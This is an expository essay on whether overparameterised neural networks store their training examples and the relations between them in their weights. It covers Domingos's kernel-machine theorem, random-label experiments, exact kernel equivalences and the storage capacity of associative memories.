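# Do overparameterised neural networks store their training examples in superposition, and the relations between them?

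## The claim and what would test it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes an output, such as a prediction of what the photograph shows. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Someone who downloads the trained network gets the weights but not the examples, so any information the network retains about the examples must be in the weights.

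One description of an overparameterised network is that its weights are a memory in which all the training examples are superimposed. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, puts this most plainly, calling the weights "a superposition of the training examples in gradient space". The fullest version adds that the weights also hold relations between the examples, including relations that no single example states. It combines three claims, each of which can be true while the next is false: the weights are a sum of contributions from the examples, individual examples can be recovered from them, and the sum also contains relations that nobody wrote down.

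### Weights, training and error

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the outputs depart from the correct answers, added up over the training examples. Its gradient, ∇L, records for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction and then repeats:

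new w = old w − ε ∇L(old w)

Here w stands for all the weights together, and ε, the learning rate, sets the step size. Most people use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few examples at a time.

The training loss is the loss on the training examples, and the test error is the share of mistakes on examples kept out of training. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships, has 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. Test error estimates the probability of a mistake on a fresh example from the same source, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call the true risk in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. A network generalises when it does well on fresh examples, and the generalisation gap is the difference between its error on fresh examples and its error on the training examples.

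An overparameterised network has enough weights to fit every training example exactly (interpolation), usually in many different ways.

### Adding examples up and getting them back

The loss is a sum over examples, so its gradient is too, and each step of gradient descent adds one contribution per example to the weights. For example, a linear model multiplies each number in the input x by its own weight and adds the results, which gives the output w·x. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that each step of stochastic gradient descent on such a model adds a multiple of one training input to w. If w starts at zero, it must therefore end as w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, a weighted sum of the n training inputs.

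A deep network trained by plain gradient descent also ends with weights equal to its initial weights plus every example's contribution at every step. Put that way, the summing claim is nearly true by construction, and it is hard to think of an observation that would refute it. But each example's contribution depends on the weights at that step, which all the other examples have shaped. The version worth testing is that a formula with one term per training example reproduces the trained network's output. Domingos proves such a formula in the limit of very small learning rates. Someone could test it on a real training run by adding up the computed terms and comparing the total with the network's output. A small difference would support the claim, and a large one would count against it. Domingos leaves open whether the result extends to more elaborate variants of gradient descent.

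A model's weights can be a weighted sum of its training inputs even if the examples can't be recovered from them. For instance, training a linear model with three weights, starting from zero, on the input (1, 0, 0) with target 2 and the input (0, 1, 0) with target 1 gives w = (2, 1, 0), which is twice the first input plus the second. Training it instead on (1, 1, 0) with target 3 and (1, −1, 0) with target 1 gives the same w, as 1.5 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. So does training it on the single example (2, 1, 0) with target 5. Nobody could tell from the final weights alone which of these three sets of examples was used.

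To support the recovery claim, a procedure must take the trained network, perhaps with a damaged copy of an example as a cue, and return the original. It must do this better for training examples than for comparable examples from outside the training set, since a network that has learned what faces look like might also repair a damaged photograph of a stranger. A failed attempt is only weak evidence against recovery, because a better procedure might succeed. Recovery is ruled out if two different training sets lead to identical weights, as in the toy model.

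### Why a perfect fit need not reveal the training points

Much of the literature blurs this distinction by using "memorisation" to mean interpolation. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020) object to this usage and reserve the word for cases where the training data can be recovered from the network. They illustrate this with one-dimensional curves, using an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input.

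Suppose a network is trained to reproduce its input, the inputs are single numbers, and the training set is 1, 2 and 4. The diagonal y = x passes through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4), so its training loss is zero. But it also returns 2.7 for 2.7 and 5 for 5, so nothing about it distinguishes the training points from other numbers. A staircase that returns 1 for every input below 1.5, 2 for inputs from 1.5 to 3, and 4 above that also has zero training loss. Its output is always 1, 2 or 4, so the set of its possible outputs is the training set.

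Both curves pass through every training point, so we can't tell them apart by their training loss. Only the staircase has recoverable memorisation, meaning that someone can extract a training example from the trained network. We need experiments to find out which kind of curve training produces, and the answer may well depend on the architecture and the data.

The staircase resembles an old statistical method, the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which stores the entire training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. The statistician's notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) calls it the original method of this kind and cites a classical result that, with unlimited data and under some smoothness assumptions, the rule's risk is at most twice that of the best possible rule. So a method can store every training example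 and still predict reasonably well on new ones.

### Three things "relation" can mean

The relation claim is the most slippery of the three, mainly because the word covers facts of very different kinds.

Similarity is one relation between examples. In the linear model, the output for a new input x is α₁(x₁·x) + … + αₙ(xₙ·x), so a training input counts for more when its dot product with x is larger. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw something like this when they fed damaged pictures to a trained autoencoder and repeatedly applied the network to its own output, and a few runs settled on a different training picture that resembled the original. Similarity technically satisfies the relation claim, because no single example contains it, but finding it adds little to what the sum already implies.

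A single training example can also state a relation. "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" links two names, and a network that completes the sentence has recalled that example or one like it.

The strong reading concerns relations that follow only from several examples together. If Ada's teacher is Boris in one example and Boris's teacher is Clara in another, then Clara taught Ada's teacher, though no example contains that fact. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, built a test on this pattern. They train a model on every link of a large branching graph, one link at a time, and on complete paths from the root to some of the branch tips. They then test it on paths to the remaining tips, which never appeared in full during training. They contrast a lookup table, which holds only the pairs seen in training, with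 what they call geometric memory, in which the arrangement of the items' internal codes also reflects indirect connections.

Correct answers to such questions would support the relation claim, provided the model answers without first writing out the intermediate steps. But the network might still store only the two stated facts and work out the relation on demand, looking up Boris in an early layer and Clara in a later one. To argue that the network stores the relation, a researcher has to show that its codes for Ada and Clara already reflect the connection before anyone asks about it. If the model recalled every link perfectly but did no better than chance on the paths, that would count against the claim. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say that the evidence for this sort of reasoning without written steps is so far limited to symbolic tasks.

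### One word for two phenomena

Domingos uses "superposition" to mean that contributions from many examples are added together in the same weights. In interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, the word usually refers to activations, the numbers a layer produces while processing a particular input. Activations change with the input, whereas weights stay fixed once training ends.

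The standard reference is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. They treat a feature of the input as a direction in the space of a layer's activations and show that small networks can represent more features than that space has dimensions. The feature directions form regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. In a pentagon, five features share two dimensions, each at 72 degrees to its neighbours. Reading one feature also picks up about 0.31 of a neighbour's signal (the cosine of 72 degrees), which is tolerable if few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. Later theory still works on the toy models. For example, *Spectral Superposition* (2026) derives these shapes from the structure of the weight matrix.

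The two phenomena can occur separately. The linear model above adds its examples together in w, but it has no hidden layer in which features could be crowded. A programmer could also write by hand the weights that place five features in a pentagon, without training the network on any examples. Evidence of crowded activations is therefore not evidence that the weights are a sum of training examples. The two meanings of superposition are connected when one of the crowded directions represents a single training example (a data-point feature) rather than something many examples share (a generalising feature).

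### The random-label experiment

Much of the interest in what overparameterised networks store comes from a 2016 experiment. Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" and no rule connected pictures to labels. They then trained a small version of Inception, a 1,649,402-weight image-recognition network, using the same optimiser and settings as for the true labels. They did the same with a larger Inception on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. The table gives their results without regularisers, which are meant to discourage overfitting.

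| Training data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted pictures made of pure noise.

The classical account of generalisation rests on capacity, roughly the range of different labellings a class of functions can fit. If capacity is small, a theorem guarantees that training error will be close to true risk. Large networks have too much capacity for this guarantee to be informative. The random-label results also rule out the suggestion that gradient descent only reaches a small, simple subset of the functions a network can express. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, if the reachable functions were simple,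 failure on the test pictures would have shown up as failure in training, and it did not. Regularisers do not explain the generalisation either, since switching them on raised the small Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Capacity alone cannot explain why the same network scored about 86% on the test pictures after training on true labels and 10% after training on random ones.

The classical guarantee still holds as a theorem, but Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that it does not apply here and that a network can generalise without one. They are unconvinced by the proposed replacement, that training prefers simple functions among the many that fit the data perfectly, because no theorem ties the simplicity of an individual function to generalisation. Zhang and colleagues had already found a version of this problem. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one preprocessing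 step halved the test error of a linear method while the size of its weights, a common stand-in for complexity, rose from about 220 to 390. Double descent, the finding that test error can fall again as models grow beyond the point of exact fit, has since added to the puzzle.

The experiment supports only a narrow version of the memory description. Random labels have no pattern to exploit, so a network that gets all 50,000 right must hold information specific to each picture, about 166,000 bits in total. But the network produces each label only when given the picture, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pictures themselves could be recovered from the network. The experiment also shows what a network can do when memorising is the only option, which may differ from what it does with true labels.

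The partly corrupted runs are better evidence on that last point. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, but test error rose steadily as that fraction grew. They interpreted this as the networks learning the remaining signal and fitting the noise by brute force, both in one set of weights. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of the debate, gives the usual account of how this can work, which is that the network follows the general pattern on inputs away from the memorised exceptions.

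### Which networks are overparameterised

The small Inception had 33 weights per training picture. Zhang and colleagues also proved that some two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 as they cropped it, that is about 102,000 weights, and Inception had sixteen times as many. Many image classifiers are similarly overparameterised, as are generative models trained on small collections. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, for example, trained an autoencoder ten layers deep and 1,024 units wide on 500 pictures.

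Large language models usually have fewer weights than training tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so they are not overparameterised in this sense. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion weights in the main network and 196 billion in an attached memory module, trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. That is about 60 tokens per weight. The ratio varies widely between models, according to figures from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) and a comparison of open models in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026).

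| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | about 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | about 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 45 trillion | about 60 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.6 billion | 15 trillion | about 212 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8 billion | 36 trillion | about 1,100 |

These ratios are a rough guide, because tokens in running text are far from independent and the number of weights does not determine capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has one adjustable parameter but infinite capacity. Still, the ratios are a reason not to assume that a result about networks that fit everything exactly also holds for a language model and its whole training corpus. It may hold for parts of the corpus. Language models reproduce some of their training text, and a model further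 trained on a few thousand examples has far more weights than it needs to fit them.

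## Proofs about how training examples add up in the weights

Domingos's theorem gives the formula needed for the summing claim, with one term per training example. The proof takes a few lines of calculus and assumes almost nothing about the network. This makes the theorem very general, but it also limits what we can conclude from it about memory.

### Deriving the theorem

Gradient descent moves the weights in small jumps. As the learning rate shrinks towards zero and the number of steps grows to compensate, the jumps merge into a smooth path w(t), where t is training time. The update rule becomes a differential equation known as gradient flow:

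dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Take any input x, which need not be a training example, and call it the query. The network's output y(x) changes during training only because the weights change. By the chain rule, its rate of change is a sum over all the weights of how sensitive the output is to that weight, multiplied by how fast the weight is moving. If ∇y(x) stands for the list of sensitivities, one per weight, then

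dy(x)/dt = ∇y(x) · dw/dt = −∇y(x) · ∇L

The loss L is a sum over training examples, and example i affects it only through the network's output at its input xᵢ. Its share of ∇L is therefore Lᵢ′ ∇y(xᵢ), where Lᵢ′ is the rate at which the loss on example i rises with the output. If the loss is half the squared error, Lᵢ′ is just the output minus the target. Substituting this gives

dy(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Lᵢ′ [∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)]

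The dot product in brackets is the tangent kernel, Kₜ(x, xᵢ). A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Under the tangent kernel, two inputs are similar if a small change to the weights that raises the output at one also raises it at the other, even if the inputs are far apart. Domingos gives the example of the peaks of a sine wave. If the model's two weights are the wave's height and frequency, the gradient with respect to those weights is the same at every peak, so the tangent kernel does not distinguish between the peaks.

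Adding up these changes from the start of training to its end at time T gives the trained network's output:

y_T(x) = y₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

This already has one term per example. Domingos takes one more step, to reach the standard form of a kernel machine, a method that predicts by comparing the query with stored training examples. He defines the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) as the tangent kernel added up over training, then multiplies and divides each term by it:

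y_T(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here b is the output of the untrained network, and aᵢ is the average of −Lᵢ′ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel. An example strongly influences the answer if the network was badly wrong about it while the example's gradient resembled the query's.

### The weights as a sum of gradients

Adding up gradient flow itself, instead of its effect on the output, gives the weights:

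w_T = w₀ − Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′ ∇y(xᵢ) dt

Domingos calls the weights a superposition of the training examples in gradient space because training adds each example to them in the form of the model's gradient at that example. He describes applying the network to a query as matching the query with every stored example at once and adding the results.

A linear model with two weights makes this concrete. Its output is w·x, so its gradient at x is x itself and its tangent kernel is the ordinary dot product. Start w at zero and train on (1, 0) with target 2 and (1, 1) with target 3, using a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. The model falls short by 2 and 3, so the first step adds 0.2 of (1, 0) and 0.3 of (1, 1), which gives w = (0.5, 0.3). The shortfalls are now 1.5 and 2.2, so the next step adds 0.15 and 0.22. Training settles at

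w = (2, 1) = 1·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1)

where each coefficient is the running total of that example's shortfalls, multiplied by the learning rate. For the query (0, 1) the model returns 1. The query's dot product with (1, 0) is 0 and with (1, 1) is 1, so the whole answer comes from (1, 1).

Training the same model from zero on (2, 0) with target 4 and (0, 1) with target 1 gives the weights 1·(2, 0) + 1·(0, 1), which is again (2, 1). Both trained models therefore return 2 for the query (1, 0). Each example in the original pair contributes 1 to that answer, whereas in the new pair (2, 0) contributes all of it. How much each example contributed therefore cannot be determined from the final weights alone.

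Deep networks add a further obstacle because their gradients depend on the weights. Computing the terms of Domingos's sum therefore requires the training examples and a record of the weights throughout training, but the finished network contains only the final weights. The theorem gives no method for recovering examples from a network, since anyone who uses it must already have them.

### How far the comparison with kernel machines goes

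An ordinary kernel machine has one fixed coefficient per training example and, usually, a kernel chosen beforehand. In Domingos's formula, the kernel isn't chosen beforehand, and aᵢ and b depend on the query, as he acknowledges in a remark. This is a significant concession, because if the coefficients may vary freely with the query, almost any function can be written as b + Σ aᵢK. The formula is therefore informative only because the proof specifies particular coefficients, and even these can be undefined. The denominator of aᵢ is the path kernel, which can be zero if the tangent kernel between two inputs is positive early in training and negative later.

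Stopping the derivation one line earlier, at the integral, avoids both problems. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, prefer that form. They point out that the network's rate of change at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine. The trained network accumulates the effects of many such machines, each with a different kernel.

Part of the output, the term b, does not come from any training example. It contains the initial network, and Domingos shows that if the loss penalises large weights, b also contains the effect of that penalty.

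The comparison holds much better in the limit of infinitely wide layers. With a suitable choice of initial weights and learning rate, the weights then barely move during training, and the tangent kernel keeps its initial value. Researchers call this fixed kernel the neural tangent kernel. The coefficients aᵢ no longer depend on the query, and it is almost literally true that the network stores examples as fixed vectors and matches them by dot product. But Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, stress that the equivalence fails at finite width. They cite evidence that the best practical networks substantially outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts, and infer that the tangent kernel changes a good deal during real training.

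The most serious limit for the memory question is that the identity holds whether or not a network generalises. The proof needs only a differentiable model and gradient flow. To the extent that the formula describes real training, it describes both the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels and the one they trained on random labels, although only the first did well on new pictures. Both networks have the same kind of sum, so any explanation of that difference has to come from the values of the kernels and errors.

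Guo and colleagues try to derive a result about generalisation from the kernel. They prove that once training with squared error has settled, the remaining error lies close to the kernel's null space, the set of functions that the kernel sends to zero and that training therefore cannot correct. However, their proof defines the loss as an average over the whole data distribution, as if training had access to every possible example, so it doesn't address the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones.

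### Exact sums for finite steps

Real training moves in finite steps, so Courtois and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over steps. They show that the remaining error is at most of the order of the sum of the squared learning rates, and that it is zero for a linear model. Their proof requires smooth networks, which excludes those using the popular ReLU unit, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

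Bell and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, remove the leftover entirely. During one step the weights move in a straight line, and the training examples' gradients at the start of the step determine its direction. The query's gradient, by contrast, keeps changing along the line. Bell and colleagues therefore hold the training gradients fixed and average only the query's gradient:

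change in y(x) = −ε Σᵢ Lᵢ′ [average of ∇y(x) along the step] · ∇y(xᵢ)

This is exact for any step size, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Adding up the steps expresses the trained network as a collection of kernel machines, one per step.

These reduce to a single kernel machine if Lᵢ′ stays the same throughout training. For classifiers, Bell and colleagues keep it constant by treating the final operation, which turns raw scores into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, and its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. This method doesn't work with squared error. It also moves some of the difficulty into the kernel. The kernel, rather than the coefficients, now depends on how wrong the network was about each example, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1.

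The proof also requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues ensure by setting its last layer to zero. They must also label training points and queries as different kinds of object to keep the kernel symmetric, so the kernel machine's output may be discontinuous.

They then computed the sum for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on a toy problem with three clusters of 1,000 points each in 100 dimensions. When they averaged the query's gradient over 100 points along each training step, the sum matched the network's output to machine precision. They repeated this with a small convolutional network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, saving the weights at every training step and using 200 points per step. With only one point per step, which amounts to the earlier approximate formula, the sum matched the network's output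 poorly.

The direct test therefore supports the summing claim, at least for small classifiers trained on the whole training set at every step. The MNIST result also shows that Domingos's small-step approximation can be noticeably inaccurate at step sizes people use in practice.

### Random batches, other optimisers and generative models

In practice, networks are trained on random batches, often with an optimiser more elaborate than gradient descent. Domingos handles random batches by counting an example's term only at the steps whose batch includes it. Guo and colleagues extend the result to several common optimisers. They approximate the discrete training steps by a continuous random process that agrees with training on average, and prove that the network's expected output is the initial output plus a sum over examples, with a remainder proportional to the learning rate.

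Each optimiser changes the terms differently. Momentum carries part of each step into later ones, so an error at one time keeps contributing, with exponentially decreasing strength. RMSprop scales down the steps of weights whose recent gradients were large, so those weights count for less in the kernel. Adam combines the two, and its leftover shrinks only with the square root of the learning rate. The Adam theorem also assumes that the momentum setting approaches 1 as the learning rate falls, although Guo and colleagues note that practitioners keep it fixed, for example at 0.9.

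An expected output is an average over all the random batches that training might have drawn, but an actual network comes from a single run. The lecture slides *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization* (Morel, Guo and He, 2026) give a bound on how far one run can differ from the average. The bound grows exponentially with training time, so it is probably too loose to be useful for long runs.

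The slides also give more accurate versions of the formula. For plain gradient descent, the correction is another sum over examples, with a kernel that accounts for the curvature of the loss. Random batches add a term that depends on the noise in the batches and the curvature of the output at the query, and this term is not a similarity between the query and any one example. Morel and colleagues found numerically that the remaining error shrank in proportion to the learning rate with the basic formula, and in proportion to the square of the learning rate with the corrections, both for gradient descent and across 20 runs with random batches.

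Guo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to diffusion models, which are generative models that learn to remove noise from pictures in stages. A diffusion model's expected output becomes a sum over all training pictures at all noise levels, and they argue that the kernel gives more weight to examples at noise levels close to the query's.

A generative adversarial network has two parts, a generator that turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator that learns to tell those pictures from real ones. Here the sum runs over the generator's random inputs, and the training pictures affect it only through the discriminator, which the proof assumes is perfect at every step. This gives little support to the idea that the generator's weights are a superposition of training pictures.

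### A linear layer as attention over its training inputs

Another exact result applies to the individual layers of a deep network. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, and nearly all networks contain such layers. In Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, the matrix after training by gradient descent is

W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜ ⊗ xₜ

where W₀ is the initial matrix, xₜ is the input the layer received on presentation t of a training example, and eₜ is the error signal that training sent back to it, scaled by minus the learning rate. The symbol ⊗ stands for the table of all products of an entry of eₜ with an entry of xₜ. Applying W to a new input x gives

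Wx = W₀x + Σₜ (xₜ · x) eₜ

This has the form of attention, a central operation in modern language models. Attention compares a query with a list of keys and adds up the values attached to them, giving more weight to values whose keys match the query better. Here the keys are the layer's past inputs and the values are its past error signals. Irie and colleagues note that the mathematics goes back to work in the 1960s on the perceptron, an early neural network. Unlike Domingos's formula, this one needs no small-step approximation, although it covers one layer at a time.

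Irie and colleagues remark that in this form "nothing is forgotten", which is true of the list of keys and values, but a trained network doesn't contain that list. In their main experiment they trained a network with two hidden layers of 800 units on MNIST for 3,000 steps of 128 images each, or 384,000 presentations. The keys and values for the middle layer come to about 614 million numbers, while its weight matrix has 640,000. Irie and colleagues also note that the same matrix has other, more compact decompositions. Their analysis requires a recording of every layer's inputs during training, so they say it can't be applied to a network that is already trained. Their introduction describes training as lossy compression, which seems a better description of what the matrix holds.

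The recordings show which training examples resemble a query inside the network. For each test picture, Irie and colleagues added up the attention to each digit's training examples and checked how often the digit with the highest total matched the network's answer.

| Layer | Match with the answer, when correct | Match with the answer, when wrong | Match with the true digit, when the answer is wrong |
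|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Middle | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Output | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

At the input layer, the attention weights are dot products between raw pictures, so learning contributes nothing to the 75.1%. The learned layers account for the rise to 84.7%. These scores also leave out the error signals, which make up half of the formula. When Irie and colleagues multiplied the attention weights by the size of the error signals, they found no consistent pattern.

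Their experiment on learning two tasks is more revealing about memory. They trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits and then on Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothes labelled with the same ten numbers. Accuracy on the digits fell from 97% to 45%. In one case the network labelled a clear handwritten 1 as a 3, and the output layer's attention was strongest on pictures of dresses, which have label 3 in Fashion-MNIST.

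The digit terms are still in the sum, and leaving out the clothing terms would restore the earlier performance, but the network cannot leave them out. The loss of performance comes from crosstalk, the error in recalling one stored item caused by others that share its weights. An example can therefore remain in the sum without the network being able to make good use of it.

### Do the proofs show that networks don't learn representations?

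Domingos thinks his theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of the data. He argues that the features a network uses are the gradients of a function its designers fixed in advance, and that gradient descent only selects among them.

Most networks end in a linear layer, and Courtois and colleagues show that the gradient of the network's output with respect to that layer's weights is the list of activations in the last hidden layer. One part of the tangent kernel is therefore the dot product of two inputs' activations in that hidden layer, which people usually call learned representations.

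A very small network shows the effect. Let the output be v(u·x), where u is a pair of weights and v is a single weight. The tangent kernel is

v²(x·x′) + (u·x)(u·x′)

If u starts at (0.1, 0) and v at 0.1, the kernel between the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) is zero. Training the network by gradient flow to output 1 for both inputs brings u to about (0.84, 0.84) and v to about 1.19. The kernel between the inputs is then 0.71, a third of the kernel between either input and itself. The inputs have become more similar by this measure because the hidden unit now responds to both.

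Domingos could reply that this similarity was available in the architecture from the start and that training only selected it. The same is true of every representation a fixed architecture can learn, so the dispute is about what "discover" means. Guo and colleagues take both sides in their introduction, describing gradient descent as selecting features from a fixed space and the kernel as changing with the data.

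Kernel methods tend to fail on queries far from their training examples, and Domingos expects the same of deep networks. Courtois and colleagues tested this by training a standard image network to fill in a shape given its outline. A simple rule for this task is to move along each row of pixels and switch between outside and inside at each crossing of the outline. After training on 10,000 shapes, the network produced output that overlapped with the correct answer by 99.8% on new shapes of the same kind. The overlap fell to 51% on a much more intricate shape, so the network had not learned the general rule.

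The results were mixed in a one-dimensional version. Each input was a row of 128 numbers, with ten ones and the rest zeros. Courtois and colleagues trained on 10,000 of the roughly 10¹⁴ possible rows. A network they had designed around the correct rule learned it when its layers were wide enough, and its error was only about 10⁻⁷ on rows with twenty ones, which it had not seen in training. Narrower versions failed unless training began very close to the right answer. Changing the size of one component also stopped the network from learning the rule.

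Courtois and colleagues conclude that networks learn only from similarity and that good extrapolation is never guaranteed. The point about guarantees is fair, but the success matters more for Domingos's inference, since a network's output can be a sum over training examples and still follow the correct rule far from them. The failures are also weak evidence for his explanation. The shape-filling network used an optimiser for which nobody had yet proved the theorem. In another experiment, networks trained by gradient descent extrapolated poorly, and switching to Adam solved the problem.

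Measurements of the kernels suggest that networks learn features, though the networks measured were small. Bell and colleagues found that training points' contributions did not follow their ordinary distance from the query, and that some points near the boundaries between classes contributed more than others in their class. They interpret this as the network using a broad aggregate of the data to fit a transformation of the input space, then doing a fairly trivial calculation.

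Guo and colleagues report that during training, the tangent kernel develops a structure that reflects the classes. This structure seems to depend heavily on what the training data covered. Morel and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 4. Those digits became well separated in gradient space, but the digits 5 to 9, which were not in the training data, did not form distinct clusters.

### Similarity as a kind of relation

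These results support the relation claim in a limited sense, because similarities between training examples affect the weights. In the linear calculation, training only on (1, 0), with target 2, would have given it a coefficient of 2. Its coefficient was 1 because (1, 1) overlaps with it and contributed the other half of the output. In a deep network, each correction for one example changes the output for another in proportion to the tangent kernel between the two.

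Some of these similarities come from training. Irie and colleagues also trained one network on images of both handwritten digits and clothes, then showed it an ankle boot, which has label 9. At the input layer, the best matching training images were mostly other ankle boots. At the output layer, the top three included handwritten digits, one of them a 9, which looks nothing like a boot but has the same label. In a small language model, a sentence about a warship's "principal role" matched training sentences about the main guns, secondary armament and primary weapon of other warships. A similarly structured sentence about a singer's first hit song was not among the top matches.

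A kernel value is only one number about a pair of inputs. The kernel between "Boris taught Ada" and "Clara taught Boris" might be high because the sentences share a name, a grammatical form or a topic, but none of these amounts to the fact that Clara taught Ada's teacher. The network's output is a sum over its training examples whether or not it correctly answers who taught Ada's teacher. Even when the answer is correct, the sum would only show how much each stated fact contributed to it, not whether the network had stored the connection between them.

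## Theory and measurement of storage capacity

Crosstalk limits how many items one set of weights can hold. The limit is easiest to calculate for a single matrix, which has the same form as the linear layer that Irie and colleagues rewrote as a sum over its past inputs.

### Adding pairs to a matrix

The matrix stores pairs of keys and values. Let kᵢ and vᵢ be the key and value of pair i, each a list of d numbers. To store N pairs, add up their tables of products, known as outer products:

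W = v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂ + … + v_N ⊗ k_N

Multiplying W by a key looks up its value. If every key has length 1, looking up key j gives

Wkⱼ = vⱼ + Σᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other pairs. The term vⱼ is the right answer and the sum is crosstalk. Crosstalk vanishes if the keys are all at right angles to one another, but d dimensions have room for only d such keys.

Suppose the keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their values are +1 and −1. Then W = (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8). Looking up (1, 0) returns 0.4, and looking up (0.6, 0.8) returns 0.24 − 0.64 = −0.4. Both answers are smaller in magnitude than the stored values because the keys have a dot product of 0.6, but their signs are still correct, which is enough to tell the positive value from the negative one.

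If both values are +1 instead, each lookup returns 1.6, so the overlap strengthens both answers. Overlap therefore introduces error when similar keys have unrelated values, but provides a crude form of generalisation when their values are similar. Capacity theorems usually assume random keys and arbitrary facts, so there are no relations between the facts for the memory to store.

Two random keys of length 1 in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±1/√d. With N such keys and values of +1 or −1, the crosstalk is a sum of N − 1 overlaps with random signs, so its typical size is √((N − 1)/d). For 100 keys in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.31. For 1,000 keys, it is about 1, as large as the stored value.

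### From Hopfield's network to dense memories

In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that uses each stored pattern as both key and value. A pattern is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. When the network starts from a damaged pattern, each unit repeatedly switches to the sign of its weighted input until nothing changes. If there is little crosstalk, the network settles on the original pattern. Each stored pattern is then an attractor, a point that all nearby points move to when a function is applied to them repeatedly. Overparameterised autoencoders can also have attractors at their training examples.

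A d-by-d matrix can store only about d/log d patterns, according to *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2024). The usual analysis assumes that the patterns are random and independent, but real pictures and sentences are neither.

Dense associative memories, which Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield introduced in 2016, reduce crosstalk by raising each overlap to a power before adding up the values. If the power is 3, a key's overlap with itself stays at 1, while a typical overlap of 0.03 with another key shrinks to about 0.00003. In 1,000 dimensions, cubing the overlaps raises the number of random keys that produces a crosstalk of 0.31 from 100 to about 6.6 million.

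The dense memory stores far more keys per dimension than the ordinary one, but fewer per weight. With single-number values, the ordinary memory has 1,000 weights for its 100 keys, or 10 per key. Multiplying out the cube in the dense memory gives a table of about 167 million distinct weights, or 25 per key.

Later versions replaced the power with an exponential, and the number of patterns they can hold grows exponentially with d. In practice such a memory is a list rather than a superposition, because it keeps every pattern separately and compares the cue with each one. Storing N patterns therefore takes about N × d numbers. Attention works similarly over the items in a language model's prompt, but those items are not stored in the model's parameters.

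### Choosing an answer from a list

A language model usually only has to score the right token above every other token, which tolerates much more crosstalk than returning an exact list of numbers. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) analyses this case. Each possible answer y has its own random code u_y, and its score for a key k is u_y · Wk.

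The right answer scores about 1. For each other stored pair, a wrong answer's score gains a term equal to the product of two overlaps, one between keys and one between answer codes. Each overlap is about 1/√d, so the product is about 1/d, and N such terms with random signs add up to about √N/d. If a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns (d = 1,000) stores 10,000 pairs, this noise is about 0.1, and the largest of the 10,000 wrong scores is typically about 0.4, well below 1. At 100,000 pairs the noise is about 0.32 and the largest wrong score usually exceeds 1, so recall fails for many keys.

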